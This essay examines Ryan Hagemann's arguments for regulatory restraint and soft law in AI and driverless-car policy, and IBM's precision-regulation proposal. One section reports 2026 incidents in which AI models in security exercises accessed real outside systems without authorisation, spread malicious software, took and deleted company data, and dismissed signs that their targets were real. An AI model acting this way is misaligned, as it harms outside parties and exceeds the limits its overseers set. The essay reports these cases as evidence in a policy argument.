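# Ryan Hagemann's case for soft law and light-touch governance of AI

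## Hagemann's career and his 2016 case against early AI regulation

Ryan Hagemann is an American technology-policy analyst who has written on driverless cars, commercial drones, biotechnology and artificial intelligence. He argues that fast-moving technologies need flexible, mostly non-binding arrangements, and that governments should hold off on detailed regulation until they know what harm it should prevent. In 2016 he asked only for regulatory restraint. In 2018 he turned to soft law, meaning guidance, codes of conduct and voluntary standards that create real expectations but can't be directly enforced. Since 2019 he has worked at IBM, which promotes what it calls precision regulation, or rules aimed at particular uses and users of a technology.

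In mid-2016 Hagemann was a technology and civil liberties analyst at the Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank that at the time described itself as libertarian. He later became its director of technology policy and senior director for policy, and in May 2019 he moved to the International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE), which applies economics to legal questions. According to his ICLE staff profile, *Ryan Hagemann*, he studied international relations at Boston University, then took a master's degree in science and technology policy at George Mason University. He went on to IBM, where he and Jean-Marc Leclerc became co-directors of the Policy Lab, a policy-research group that IBM launched at the World Economic Forum in Davos. According to the Tech Council of Australia, which hosted him at a roundtable in Canberra, he leads IBM's dealings with governments around the world on AI rules.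 An undated BBB National Programs profile, *Ryan Hagemann*, lists him as Global AI Policy Issue Lead and co-director of the lab.

### Acting before harm or after it

Hard law is the body of statutes, treaties and formally adopted regulations that a government can enforce directly. It can apply before or after harm occurs. Prior rules set requirements that a firm must meet before it sells anything. A drug maker, for example, has to show that a medicine is safe before patients may buy it. Remedies after harm let the firm sell but make it pay if someone gets hurt, usually through a lawsuit or a fine. Prior rules can prevent injuries that no payment would undo, but they force the regulator to guess which features of a product are dangerous. Later remedies are based on the facts of an actual injury, but they come too late for the person injured and deter only firms that expect to be in business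 and solvent when they have to pay.

Prediction is hardest when the product keeps changing. Technology tends to change faster than the law that governs it, which policy analysts call the pacing problem. A legislature may take years to agree on a definition, which by then describes the previous generation of machines. *Co-Governance and the Future of AI Regulation* (2025), a chapter in the *Harvard Law Review*, says that complexity, speed and the variety of expected effects make AI hard for legislators, and suggests that the usual top-down approach may suit it badly.

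The pacing problem supports writing detailed rules early about as well as it supports holding off, though people who invoke it mostly argue for holding off. If law takes years to arrive, a government that starts drafting only once the harm is visible will be years late. This matters for Hagemann's 2016 position, which was to wait.

### The July 2016 filing

On 22 July 2016, Hagemann responded to a request for information on AI from the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. Hagemann (2016), in *Public Interest Comment*, addressed only one of the office's topics, the social and economic implications of AI, in under 1,900 words. He wrote for the Niskanen Center and is the only named author. He recommended that officials stop speaking of doomsday scenarios and that they adopt regulatory restraint, intervening in AI only once harm becomes "realistic enough to merit government intervention."

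The reasoning behind them runs roughly as follows.

1. Nobody can quantify the risk of a runaway AI, and such a thing may not even be possible.
2. Officials should weigh only harms that exist or that they can predict.
3. Alarm among officials produces premature rules.
4. Premature rules forfeit real benefits.
5. Private developers are already working on the risks, so the government can afford to wait.

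Hagemann's starting point was a fair description of AI in 2016. The best-known systems were IBM's Watson and the Google DeepMind program that had just beaten a champion at the board game Go. Hagemann quoted Ed Felten, then deputy chief technology officer of the United States, as saying that AI was confined to "narrow, specific tasks." *The Decentralization, Distribution, and Democratization of Artificial Intelligence* (Hagemann, 2016), published a few weeks before the filing, responded to Elon Musk's warning that some AI futures would not be benign. Hagemann called Musk's way of putting the fear rational, but he thought people were overlooking the AI already around them, in search engines and factory robots, which did not threaten civilisation.

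Hagemann argued that officials should disregard the danger of runaway AI because nobody can quantify it. His argument rests on a distinction he took, in a footnote, from the economist Frank Knight. In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921), Knight separated risk, where one can calculate the odds or estimate them from past frequencies, from uncertainty, where one cannot. An insurer knows roughly how many houses in a city will burn down each year, but nobody has comparable figures for runaway AIs because there has never been one. Hagemann therefore called the danger "entirely speculative" and advised officials to approach it with "dismissive skepticism."

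Knight's distinction doesn't support so strong a conclusion. He drew it to explain where profit comes from. An insurer can price a measurable risk, so competition erodes any special gain from bearing it, while an entrepreneur makes a profit or loss by acting where nobody can compute the odds. Knight's entrepreneurs use judgment about what they can't measure rather than treating it as zero, and much of business consists of doing so.

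A little arithmetic shows what goes wrong when an official treats it as zero. Suppose a rule costs C in lost benefits, and would avert a share e of some damage D that has a probability p of happening. The rule is worth having if

p × e × D > C.

Hagemann would in effect have officials put off the cost-benefit calculation until someone supplies p, the probability of the disaster. They could instead calculate how high p would have to be for the rule to pay for itself. That threshold is C / (e × D), where C is the rule's cost, D is the loss from the disaster, and e is the share of that loss the rule would avert. A hypothetical rule that costs $1 billion and would avert half of a $1 trillion loss pays for itself at any probability above 0.2%. An official can sensibly judge whether the probability might exceed 0.2% without a record of past disasters.

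Hagemann could make a good reply using the same formula. If the imagined damage is a thousand times greater, the threshold falls to 0.0002%, and it would be hard to show that any given catastrophe is less likely than that. A large enough imagined disaster could therefore justify any rule, including contradictory ones, such as a ban on AI because it might kill everyone and a crash programme to build it because it might save everyone. "It is often possible to imagine catastrophic consequences of new technologies," he wrote, and he was right that officials need some standard for deciding which ones to act on. The dispute is over what that standard should be. Requiring a measured frequency is very strict, because it rules out other kinds of evidence, such as a worked-out mechanism, a near miss, or a laboratory result that shows the dangerous ability in a milder form. Hagemann's own wording leaves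 some room for such evidence, because he told officials to attend to "actual or predictable risks," and one can predict a harm that has not yet occurred.

His policy of waiting works better for some kinds of harm than others. If an automated hiring tool rejects qualified applicants, complaints will reveal the pattern, courts can compensate people, and the next rule will be better because of the experience. Waiting doesn't help when the harm comes all at once or can't be reversed, because lawmakers get the information only when the damage happens. A bad rule can also last for decades after the reasons for it are gone, but a legislature can still repeal the rule, and it can't undo some of these harms.

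The filing offers less support for the claims about alarm and lost benefits than their role in the argument would suggest. Hagemann held that officials who speculate about "cinematic worst-case scenarios" invite reckless regulation, and he cited a warning against "techno-panic" from Robert Atkinson, president of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank. He gave no example of alarm leading to a bad AI rule. His blog post does include an example of alarm with a different result. According to Hagemann, Musk founded OpenAI because he feared a despotic superintelligence.

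He was more concrete about benefits. He listed better screening for autism, disease prevention through genomics, and devices that help people with impaired sight or hearing. He added that early regulation would deter investors, and that AI, robotics and internet-connected devices are so interconnected that heavy regulation of one would hurt the others. These benefits are real, but whether a rule aimed at runaway AI would affect autism screening depends on how legislators write it. Hagemann also asked for a number for the risks, yet gave only examples of the benefits and no estimate of the harm premature regulation would do. He would defend this by saying that the benefits, unlike the catastrophe, had already begun to arrive.

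Hagemann conceded that AI would certainly eliminate some low-skilled jobs, and he recommended unemployment insurance, retraining and other public help for the people who lost them. This job loss is a fair example of what he meant by a predictable harm, and he wanted to ease its effects without regulating the technology.

Hagemann offered two pieces of evidence that private developers were "ahead of the curve." One was OpenAI, which had organised itself as a nonprofit and described itself as "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return." This evidence is weaker now. By June 2026, The Next Web (2026) was reporting that OpenAI was preparing to go public, after spending $34 billion in the previous year. A stock listing doesn't prove that a company neglects safety, but it does show that OpenAI was able to give up the freedom from financial pressure that Hagemann relied on in 2016.

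The other piece of evidence was a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a small nonprofit. Hagemann cited it to show that researchers were thinking carefully about how machines such as driverless cars make decisions, but the agenda, by Nate Soares and Benya Fallenstein, is about how to align machines smarter than people with human interests. MIRI had no products on the market, and it did this work because it took seriously the scenario that Hagemann dismissed as fit for science fiction and "high-school debate clubs." So his reassurance that private parties were dealing with the danger relied partly on the work of people who thought the danger was real and the problem unsolved. One could defend his argument by saying that researchers may speculate freely because they can't coerce anyone, while officials should refrain because they can. Hagemann seems to have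 had something like this in mind, since he also quoted with approval a call by the Future of Life Institute, another nonprofit, for more research on AI safety. But then the case for waiting depends on that research succeeding before anyone needs it.

### Whether the condition still holds

Hagemann's filing left room for regulating AI later. He wrote that regulators should hold off "for the time being" while monitoring the technology, and he set a condition for intervening, but his two statements of it don't quite match. In his summary, intervention becomes legitimate when the *prospect* of harm is realistic enough. In his conclusion, someone must first show a clear need by weighing "real harms against real benefits," which seems to require that the harm has already happened. He didn't specify a threshold or say who would decide when AI had crossed it.

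Two findings about computer security from late 2026 bear on the condition. In September Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published an assessment of four incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real outside systems. All four happened during security exercises in which the models were told that they were in a simulation with no internet connection, but a configuration error had left them connected. In one incident a model published malicious software that 15 outside systems installed. In another, a model took user data in bulk from a real company and deleted records. Anthropic called the incidents serious. It judged that the models had been reckless and had explained away evidence that their targets were real.

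Anthropic also cautioned against concluding too much. The models were running without the safeguards that ship with its public products, pursued only the exercises they had been given, and did not try to hide what they had done. The company thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use. But a configuration error can't explain everything. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate case, reported by the UK's AI Security Institute, in which testers deliberately gave a Claude model internet access and the model then took a series of unauthorised actions.

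The incidents also show how hard it is for a regulator who does not intervene to "keep watch". One of the four occurred in January 2026, but Anthropic didn't find it until August because its first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, had missed it. In July the company had described the incidents it then knew of as closer to operational failures, but by September it had changed its mind. If the developer needed that long to find and understand events in its own records, an official who relies on what developers choose to publish will learn of them even later.

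The other finding is that two OpenAI models, when testers asked them to attack, compromised the hardest simulated company network that the AI Security Institute, a British government body, had built. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), which the institute published on 1 December 2026, reports that they did so without human help in every run they completed. In April the institute had reported the first model to complete a much easier exercise, against a small and weakly defended network. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that the newer model succeeded in 12 out of 12 runs and its predecessor in 11 out of 11, while an older OpenAI model failed every time. The newer model's median run cost $168. The institute had spent five months on the network, and its chief executive, Henry de Zoete, said they had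 expected it "to hold for a lot longer."

Here too the conditions favoured the attacker. The institute had switched off the models' safeguards, and Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave the model a head start. Twelve out of twelve is the sort of frequency Knight would have recognised, but it measures success in a test, not the probability that someone will use such a model to break into a particular hospital or bank.

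Hagemann's condition seems to be met, on either wording, for attacks on computer systems. Such attacks are a realistic prospect, and at least one company has lost data to a model that nobody had told to attack it. Felten's remark about narrow, specific tasks no longer describes the technology. The evidence is thinner for the runaway AI that Hagemann was chiefly arguing about. Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task in any of the four incidents, and there are still no data on how often runaway AI occurs. But anyone defending "dismissive skepticism" now has to account for models that disregarded evidence of real-world harm and carried on, which was a thought experiment in 2016.

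None of this shows which intervention would be worth its cost. The cost-benefit analysis Hagemann asked for still requires an estimate of costs, which depend on the particular rule and on who has to obey it.

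## Soft law: the argument for it and the test of driverless cars

By January 2017 Hagemann no longer thought it was enough to tell regulators to hold off. In *New Rules for New Frontiers*, a post he called a proto-manifesto, Hagemann (2017) wrote that a bare call for a hands-off approach "tends to ring hollow," because agencies have a duty to protect the public and voters won't accept inaction. The post gave regulators a procedure to follow, which he developed over the next two years, alone and with co-authors, into a general case for soft law.

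### The 2017 procedure

Hagemann meant the procedure for any technology without a precedent, from AI to gene editing. It runs as follows.

1. Industry issues standards and best practices for its own technology.
2. A federal agency hosts a review of them by companies, officials and other interested parties, with clear goals. The agency doesn't dictate the result, and nobody presumes that regulation will follow.
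3. The public can comment throughout.
4. Firms have "default approval" to keep operating in the meantime.
5. Regulators watch what happens and propose new rules only if a risk assessment warrants them.

Hagemann starts with industry because the engineers who build a product know more about it than officials do. That is usually true, but it causes a problem at the end of the procedure, when officials have to assess the risk. Firms hold much of the information officials need, and no step requires them to share it. Because approval is the default, a lack of evidence also favours the firm, whereas a drug maker without evidence cannot sell its drug.

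His main example was privacy rules for commercial drones. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration, part of the Commerce Department, brought privacy advocates and drone companies together, and they agreed on voluntary best practices in 2016. Hagemann admitted that such negotiations tend to be long and have uncertain goals, which is a problem for a method valued for its speed.

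### What counts as soft law

Hagemann published two law-review articles on the subject in 2018. He wrote one alone for the spring issue of the Washburn Law Journal, reusing the manifesto's main title. He wrote the other, *Soft Law for Hard Problems*, with Adam Thierer and Jennifer Huddleston (then Skees) of the Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre at George Mason University.

Hagemann and his co-authors took their definition of soft law from the legal scholars Gary Marchant and Braden Allenby. With soft law, a safety agency might publish advice on testing, so that carmakers know what the agency wants but break no law by ignoring it. Hagemann and his co-authors added the term "soft criteria" for the concrete products of such a system, including guidance documents, opinion letters, voluntary standards and best practices. In a multistakeholder process, government, industry, civil society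 and academics seek consensus on soft criteria, which they then endorse or discard.

In the American Action Forum's *What Policymakers Need to Know About “Soft Law”*, Hagemann called that process the essential feature that makes soft law's expectations legitimate. But agencies often issue guidance without such a process. Huddleston (2019), in *Disrupting Deference for Disruptive Technology*, noted that the federal road-safety regulator released its 2016 guidance on driverless cars without first holding a formal comment period. By Hagemann's own test, the legitimacy of such guidance is doubtful.

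In the joint article, the co-authors claimed that soft law had already become the dominant way of governing technology in the United States, and supported this with a partial inventory covering driverless cars, drones, internet-connected devices and medical technology. Hagemann, Majkut and colleagues (2018), in *The Policymaker's Guide to Emerging Technologies*, likewise called soft law the "de facto system" for making new rules. An inventory can show that soft law is common, but not that it dominates unless it is compared with the hard law in the same fields. Huddleston herself wrote that soft-law actions take so many forms that they are almost impossible to count. Counting documents could also mislead. In medicine, for example, the Food and Drug Administration issues more than 100 guidance documents a year, according to slides that the three co-authors prepared in February 2018, but much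 of that guidance explains how to meet binding requirements.

The normative claim, that soft law is the best option available, is more tentative in Hagemann's joint work than in his solo writing. He and his co-authors called their conclusions "somewhat reluctant" in their slides, and *'Soft Law' Is Eating the World*, an October 2018 Mercatus Center essay, says soft law "may provide the best solutions we can hope for." Writing alone for the American Action Forum, Hagemann called it "an ideal compromise." The main grounds for the claim are the pacing problem and a Congress too gridlocked to legislate well. If Congress can't act, the realistic alternative to soft law is often no law at all, which is much easier to improve on than a well-drafted statute.

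### Five advantages and three drawbacks

Hagemann (2018), in *All Roads Lead to Soft Law*, summarised the Washburn article and listed five advantages of soft law:

- Regulators can learn by trial and error while the technology develops.
- It works as a "political steam valve," relieving pressure on policymakers to act before any harm has occurred.
- It makes rulemaking more transparent, adaptable and responsive.
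- It builds trust and gives people with conflicting views a reason to compromise.
- Supporters of innovation can use it to push back against excessively cautious proposals.

He also gave three drawbacks. Soft law offers less legal certainty over the long term. It can erode trust in institutions and give industry more ways to capture its regulators. And people hostile to technology can use it to influence the rules.

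Soft law gives supporters of innovation and their opponents the same opening, so it is hard to count that opening as a net advantage. Relieving the pressure for an early rule is a benefit only if the rule would have been a bad one, and it is a drawback if the rule would have prevented an irreversible harm.

Recent AI policy shows the loss of certainty. Liu (2026), in *How AI’s Soft Law Sandcastles Can Become Hard Law Skyscrapers*, describes how the Trump administration rescinded earlier executive orders on AI oversight and turned the federal AI Safety Institute into a Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In June 2026 the same administration issued another executive order creating a federal review framework for frontier models. Another president can quickly abolish an arrangement that is quick to adjust, so a company planning five years ahead may prefer a statute, even one it dislikes.

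### Whether firms deliver

The most obvious objection to soft law is that nobody has to comply. In 2021, Carlos Ignacio Gutierrez and Gary Marchant published a catalogue of 634 soft-law programmes for AI from around the world, and found that about two-thirds had no public mechanism for ensuring that promises were kept. Companies may keep promises that nobody checks, but outsiders usually can't tell whether they do. The finding didn't turn the two scholars against soft law, which they call an "agile and effective" approach to AI in the subtitle of *Soft Law 2.0* (Marchant and Gutierrez, 2023).

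Soft law has a longer record in environmental policy. Coglianese's *Environmental Soft Law as a Governance Strategy* examines three voluntary schemes: the ISO 14001 standard for environmental management, certification of sustainable forestry, and the LEED standards for green buildings. Under ISO 14001, a company sets its own environmental goals, plans how to meet them, checks its progress and adjusts. Some businesses hoped that showing they could manage themselves this way would reduce pressure for more regulation, which is Hagemann's steam valve from the company's side. Coglianese found modest participation in all three schemes and apparently small environmental effects.

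Coglianese chose these schemes because they are well studied, and he doesn't present them as a representative sample. They are also private programmes, while Hagemann and his co-authors wrote mostly about guidance and negotiations led by federal agencies. An agency that can write a binding rule later may get more cooperation than a standards body that can't. Still, the schemes are among the best-documented examples of soft law, and they give little reason to expect large effects from voluntary standards alone. Coglianese allows that soft law may sometimes be better than doing nothing, which is close to what Hagemann and his co-authors reluctantly conclude.

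Hagemann's answer to industry capture was to involve more people in making the rules. Writing for the American Action Forum, he drew on *Responsive Regulation* (1992), in which Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite proposed giving public-interest groups access to the regulator's information, a place in the negotiations, and the same standing as the regulator to sue or prosecute under the statute. A voluntary code provides at most the first two, because there is no statute to sue under. A group that loses the argument therefore has no recourse except publicity.

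### Agencies, courts and the end of Chevron deference

Other critics worry that agencies will use soft law to escape legal checks. When a federal agency writes a binding rule, it normally has to publish a draft and take comments, and anyone the rule harms can sue. The agency can issue guidance without taking comments. Huddleston quotes a federal appeals court, which in 2000 described the result as law made "without notice and comment, without public participation, and without publication." A carmaker that depends on the agency's goodwill may obey guidance as if it were binding, then struggle to challenge it because it formally requires nothing. Strauss (2019) reports that courts commonly ask whether nominally soft law is "practically binding." He thinks this test confuses guidance that properly directs an agency's own staff with guidance that improperly binds the public.

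This objection and the complaint about weak enforcement can each be right about different firms, though they seem to contradict each other. An established manufacturer with many products before the agency has reason to comply with its guidance, while a start-up with little to lose can ignore it.

Hagemann traced part of soft law's rise to the courts. In *Chevron v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1984), the Supreme Court told judges to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. In Hagemann's account, this gave agencies more discretion and made rulemaking less formal. The Court overruled *Chevron* in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* in June 2024, and judges now decide for themselves what an ambiguous statute means.

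The ruling does limited damage to his account. Huddleston pointed out in 2019 that *Chevron* rarely applied to soft law, because it covered agencies that had gone through rulemaking. Courts judge most guidance under *Skidmore*, which gives an agency's view as much weight as its reasoning deserves, or *Auer*, which defers to an agency's reading of its own regulations. *Loper Bright* left *Skidmore* in place, and the Supreme Court had already narrowed *Auer* in 2019. The causes that Hagemann and his co-authors stressed most, fast technology and a slow Congress, do not depend on judicial deference.

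The indirect effects could strengthen or weaken soft law. Binding rules based on vague statutes are now more likely to fail in court, so agencies have another reason to issue guidance instead. But some firms cooperate with guidance because they fear a binding rule, and that threat is now weaker wherever the agency's authority is unclear. Road safety is less exposed to these effects, because Congress expressly authorised the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) to set vehicle standards and order recalls.

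### Driverless cars: the cost of delay

Hagemann began writing about driverless cars before he adopted the term soft law. In *Removing Roadblocks to Intelligent Vehicles and Driverless Cars* (2015), Thierer and Hagemann argued for "permissionless innovation," under which people may try a new technology unless someone makes a compelling case that the technology poses a serious and immediate threat. They expected courts to deal with injuries through ordinary liability law as cases arose.

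Thierer and Hagemann's strongest argument was the number of people killed by human drivers. Road crashes killed 33,561 people in the United States in 2012, and driver error is thought to be the main cause of over 90% of crashes. They cited estimates by the Eno Center for Transportation, a research organisation, of how many lives driverless cars would save each year.

| Share of cars that are driverless | Lives saved per year |
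|---|---|
| 10% | 1,100 |
| 50% | 9,600 |
| 90% | 21,700 |

Three years later, Hagemann (2018), in *Automated Vehicle Policy Summit*, told the Department of Transportation that "every day of delay results in lives lost." Taken literally this was an exaggeration, since hardly any driverless cars were on the road and a day without them cost almost nothing that day. But there is a better version of the argument. Let S be the number of lives saved per day once the cars have spread as far as they ever will. If a rule delays the whole process by d days, every later stage also arrives d days late, and the total loss over time is

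d × S.

On Eno's highest estimate S is about 59, so each day of delay eventually costs about 59 lives.

This calculation depends on the cars being as safe as Eno assumed. In the table, adoption rises ninefold while lives saved rise almost twentyfold, so Eno's estimates include improvements in safety as the cars spread. The calculation also leaves out any safety benefit from the rule itself. Suppose a rule delays the cars by 100 days but makes them safe enough to raise S by 10%. The delay leads to 100 × S more deaths, but the rule then saves an extra 0.1 × S lives every day, so it makes up for the delay after 1,000 days of full adoption, or less than three years. If the rule raised S by only 1%, that would take 27 years. Hagemann was right that delay can be deadly, but whether a particular rule is worth the delay depends on how much safer it makes the cars.

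### Guidance that nobody had to follow

The federal government published its first driverless-car guidance in September 2016, under President Obama, and raised the possibility of approving vehicles before sale. Hagemann opposed pre-sale approval, and in *Federal Automated Vehicle Policy* (2016) called state and federal regulatory policy the biggest hurdle to deployment. A year later, under President Trump, NHTSA replaced the guidance with a document that listed 12 voluntary safety elements and invited companies to publish assessments of their own safety. In *Automated Driving Systems* (2017), Hagemann especially praised the agency's statement that it had no mechanism to compel anyone to submit an assessment.

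On 18 March 2018, thirteen days after Hagemann's filing on the harms of delay, a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. Hagemann had praised the safety assessments for being voluntary, but in 2019, after investigating the crash, the National Transportation Safety Board recommended that NHTSA make them compulsory for companies testing on public roads.

The Department of Transportation issued a third version of its guidance, *Automated Vehicles 3.0*, in October 2018. The department kept the guidance voluntary, extended it to trucks, and announced that it would no longer assume that a driver is human. Hagemann (2018), in *Three Cheers for Autonomous Vehicle Policy Guidance v3.0*, called it a "paradigmatic example" of soft law. Safety campaigners disliked it largely because it was soft law. In Streetsblog USA's *Feds Will Allow Self-Driving Cars to Keep Safety Performance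 Secret* (2018), Advocates for Auto and Highway Safety complained that companies could release "glossy marketing brochures" instead of data that would let the public judge their cars.

Hagemann never wanted soft law alone, though. He supported two bills in Congress that would have stopped states from setting their own design and performance standards, which only hard law can do reliably. As a reason for updating federal standards, he and his co-authors noted in their Mercatus Center essay that Audi was keeping its most automated car out of the United States because the rules were uncertain, even though nothing expressly prohibited it. Voluntary guidance had failed to reassure the company. The industry was still asking for a national framework in 2025. Owens (2025), chief legal officer of the driverless-vehicle company Nuro, argued for one in *Enabling American Innovation Through a National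 Safety Framework for Autonomous Vehicles*.

### The 40% fall in Tesla crashes

Hagemann's 2017 manifesto offered one piece of evidence that watching and waiting had already worked. After a fatal crash in 2016 involving Tesla's Autopilot, NHTSA investigated and reported that Tesla's crash rate had fallen by almost 40% once the cars had Autosteer, the part of Autopilot that keeps a car in its lane. Hagemann argued that an early ban would have prevented anyone from collecting this data.

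The figure compared airbag deployments before and after Autosteer was installed. They fell from 1.3 to 0.8 per million miles. Quality Control Systems, a statistics consultancy, obtained the underlying data after suing under the Freedom of Information Act and published a reanalysis in February 2019. For many of the cars, the records left out some of the miles driven before installation, which made the earlier crash rate look too high. If a car had driven 10,000 miles without Autosteer and the records showed only 4,000, its earlier crash rate would appear to be two and a half times the true rate, and the later rate would look like an improvement.

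The consultancy found complete mileage data for only 5,714 of the 43,781 cars, and in that group the crash rate rose by 59% after installation. Tesla fairly objected that this was a small part of the fleet, and those cars may have been unusual. The reanalysis still shows that the 40% figure was unreliable, though not that Autosteer caused crashes. NHTSA had said in 2018 that it hadn't assessed how effective Autosteer was. Autosteer also requires an attentive human driver, so even a reliable figure would have been weak evidence about cars without one.

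Hagemann couldn't have known this in January 2017, when he was quoting the responsible agency. But his procedure depends on regulators observing accurately, and here the regulator published a flawed figure that stood for two years, until an outsider sued for the data.

### From voluntary assessments to compulsory reports

In June 2021 NHTSA ordered companies to report crashes involving automated driving or advanced driver assistance. It relaxed the order in 2025 but kept it. The order uses compulsion mainly to let regulators observe, whereas the manifesto put observation before compulsion. One could still read the order as the last step of Hagemann's procedure, in which regulators respond to what they have seen.

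A crash in San Francisco in October 2023 showed why mandatory reporting matters. A human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a General Motors company. The taxi struck her and then dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise left the dragging out of its reports to NHTSA and later agreed to pay a $1.5 million penalty. NHTSA could not have sought that penalty if Cruise had only failed to submit a voluntary assessment. California suspended the company's permits, and General Motors eventually gave up on robotaxis.

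Waymo, the driverless-taxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, has a far better record. Its own published analyses have found that its cars are involved in far fewer injury crashes than human drivers over the same distance. Outsiders can check its crashes against the compulsory reports, so this is good evidence for what Thierer and Hagemann predicted about injuries. Deaths are harder to judge because American drivers are involved in only a little over one fatal crash per 100 million miles, so a precise comparison needs a very large number of driverless miles.

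Waymo's success doesn't show whether soft law was the right policy. The company built much of its business in California, which requires state permits for driverless cars despite federal advice that states leave vehicle safety to NHTSA. The permits evidently didn't stop Waymo from expanding, but nobody knows whether it would have expanded faster, or less safely, without them.

The permit system also let California suspend Cruise's permits about three weeks after the San Francisco crash. Cruise then paused its driverless operations nationwide, while Waymo kept its permits. California had watched a technology in use and stopped only the company that was going wrong, much as Hagemann recommended. It acted only after a pedestrian had suffered serious injuries, but it could act quickly because it had binding authority over the company. The suspension also fits a proposal by Mark Fagan of Harvard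 in The Regulatory Review's *The Road Ahead for Autonomous Vehicle Regulation* (2026) that the federal government certify that vehicles are safe and the states oversee their daily operation.

Much less hard law applies to AI in general than to driverless cars. In their 2018 slides, Hagemann, Huddleston and Thierer listed driverless cars among the technologies "born captive," with laws and an agency already in place, and AI among those "born free," meaning that it would develop more easily. But a regulator without powers over recalls, reporting or permits can do little when voluntary standards fail. Marchant observes in *"Soft Law" Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that many of AI's risks fall outside any existing agency's jurisdiction.

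## Precision regulation at IBM and the case of facial recognition

In January 2020, IBM published *Precision Regulation for Artificial Intelligence*, in which Hagemann and Jean-Marc Leclerc, his co-director at IBM's Policy Lab, proposed duties that would apply to AI companies before any harm occurred. They wrote that it was "past time to move from principles to policy." Because both men were writing for their employer, the paper is better evidence of what Hagemann was prepared to defend in public than of what he would have written alone.

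### Pillars, roles and risk

The proposal has three pillars. Companies should be accountable in proportion to the risk of an application and their role in it. They should be open about where and how they use AI and why it reaches its conclusions. They should also test their systems for bias and security flaws before release, then again as needed.

A company can be a provider, an owner or both. A provider supplies research, tools or interfaces for an AI system, while an owner trains, controls or operates it in real use. The line between the two is blurry. A vendor that trains a CV-screening model and sells it to an employer seems to be both provider and owner, and the employer that runs it is another owner.

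Every provider and owner would first assess its own system's intended use and end-user, how heavily that user relies on the system, and how much the system does without human involvement. The EU later wrote a similar idea into law with the risk tiers of its AI Act.

A spam filter may well be more automated than the CV-screening tool, since nobody approves each message it diverts, but it is low-risk because its mistakes do little harm and the user can look in the junk folder. The CV tool is high-risk because of its use and the recruiter's reliance on it. A recruiter who receives 2,000 CVs and reads only the top 50 relies on the tool almost completely, and the applicant in 900th place never finds out why nobody called.

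Hagemann and Leclerc give no weights for combining these factors, so a company that wants a low rating could choose weights that produce one. The risk can also change after the sale. If the employer first uses the tool only to rank CVs and later lets it reject the bottom half automatically, the risk rises even though the vendor has changed nothing.

The five duties would apply to the two products roughly as follows.

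| Duty | CV-screening tool | Spam filter |
|---|---|---|
| Lead AI ethics official | Vendor and employer each name someone who answers for the tool | The same official has little to do |
| Rules matched to risk | A detailed assessment, which the company keeps and an auditor could check | A brief appraisal |
| Disclosure | The employer tells applicants that software ranks their CVs | Possibly none |
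| Explanation | An applicant can learn why she ranked low, and the companies keep records of the data behind the model | None in ordinary use |
| Bias testing | The vendor tests before sale and the employer retests in use | A basic check for errors and security |

A bias test might compare the rates at which the tool selects men and women. If 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply, and the tool puts forward 200 of the men and 120 of the women, the selection rates are 20% and 12%, a ratio of 0.6. Under a rule of thumb that American regulators adopted in 1978, a ratio below 0.8 suggests discrimination. The vendor can run this test on sample CVs, but it needs the employer's help to run it on actual applicants.

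### What would bind a company

Anti-discrimination law already binds the employer in this example, and Hagemann and Leclerc wanted it to keep applying when software makes or assists the decision. They also wrote about "requiring" disclosure, which implies a legal duty. Their other proposals were softer. They wanted companies to keep auditable records of high-risk assessments, but they named no auditor, no regulator to receive the records and no penalty for false records. For bias testing, they expressly preferred agreed definitions, best practices and global standards to new AI-specific requirements. Bodies such as America's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) would convene interested parties to write the standards, and companies would adopt them voluntarily.

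To encourage adoption, governments could offer a liability safe harbour, which limits what a company owes if it followed a recognised standard. A vendor with the right certificate might pay less, or nothing, when a rejected applicant sues. The standard would be soft law, but only hard law can provide the protection. Hagemann and Leclerc didn't specify which claims the safe harbour would cover. It would have to exclude discrimination claims, or at least not block them, to fit with their insistence that illegal discrimination stay illegal.

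The paper departs from Hagemann's earlier position, though less than its call for "policy" suggests. In 2016 he wanted officials to wait for realistic harm, and in 2017 he wanted firms to have default approval while regulators watched. By 2020 he accepted that companies should assess and test high-risk systems in advance. But the proposal largely keeps default approval, because a company could still sell a tool that did badly in its own tests unless an existing law prevented it. The standards process also closely resembles the multistakeholder process he already favoured. In TechTarget's *IBM's Policy Lab calls for AI regulation*, Hagemann said companies should test for bias early and regularly, and described plans to build support for formal standards through NIST and its international and European counterparts.

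The paper is more lenient than Hagemann's earlier work in one respect. In 2015, he and Thierer relied on the courts to deal with injuries from driverless cars as they arose, and a safe harbour weakens that remedy. A demanding standard may reduce injuries in exchange, but if industry writes an easy one, which is the capture Hagemann listed among soft law's drawbacks, injured people lose a legal claim and get little in return.

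### What the poll asked

Hagemann and Leclerc supported their proposal with a poll in which 62% of Americans and 70% of Europeans preferred precision regulation, and fewer than 10% in either place wanted "broad regulation." IBM commissioned the poll, Morning Consult's *Technology Regulation, Climate Change, and AI* (2020), which surveyed 3,259 adults in the United States and six European countries.

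Respondents could choose precision regulation, described as "an approach that carefully targets policy to address harmful uses of technology," broad regulation, described as "an approach that bans the use of the entire technology," or "don't know." They could not choose a licence for powerful systems, a safety standard for every use, or no new rules. The answers show that few people want to ban a whole technology, which is a much weaker finding than public support for IBM's programme. Even with a ban as the alternative, 31% of Americans weren't sure. The question was also about technology in general, not AI.

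Morning Consult asked better questions elsewhere in the survey. About 65% of Americans and 74% of Europeans supported testing AI for fairness, bias, robustness and security before and after deployment, and 64% and 72% supported requiring disclosure "as appropriate." These results support particular duties in the paper, but they don't show that people wanted the duties to be voluntary.

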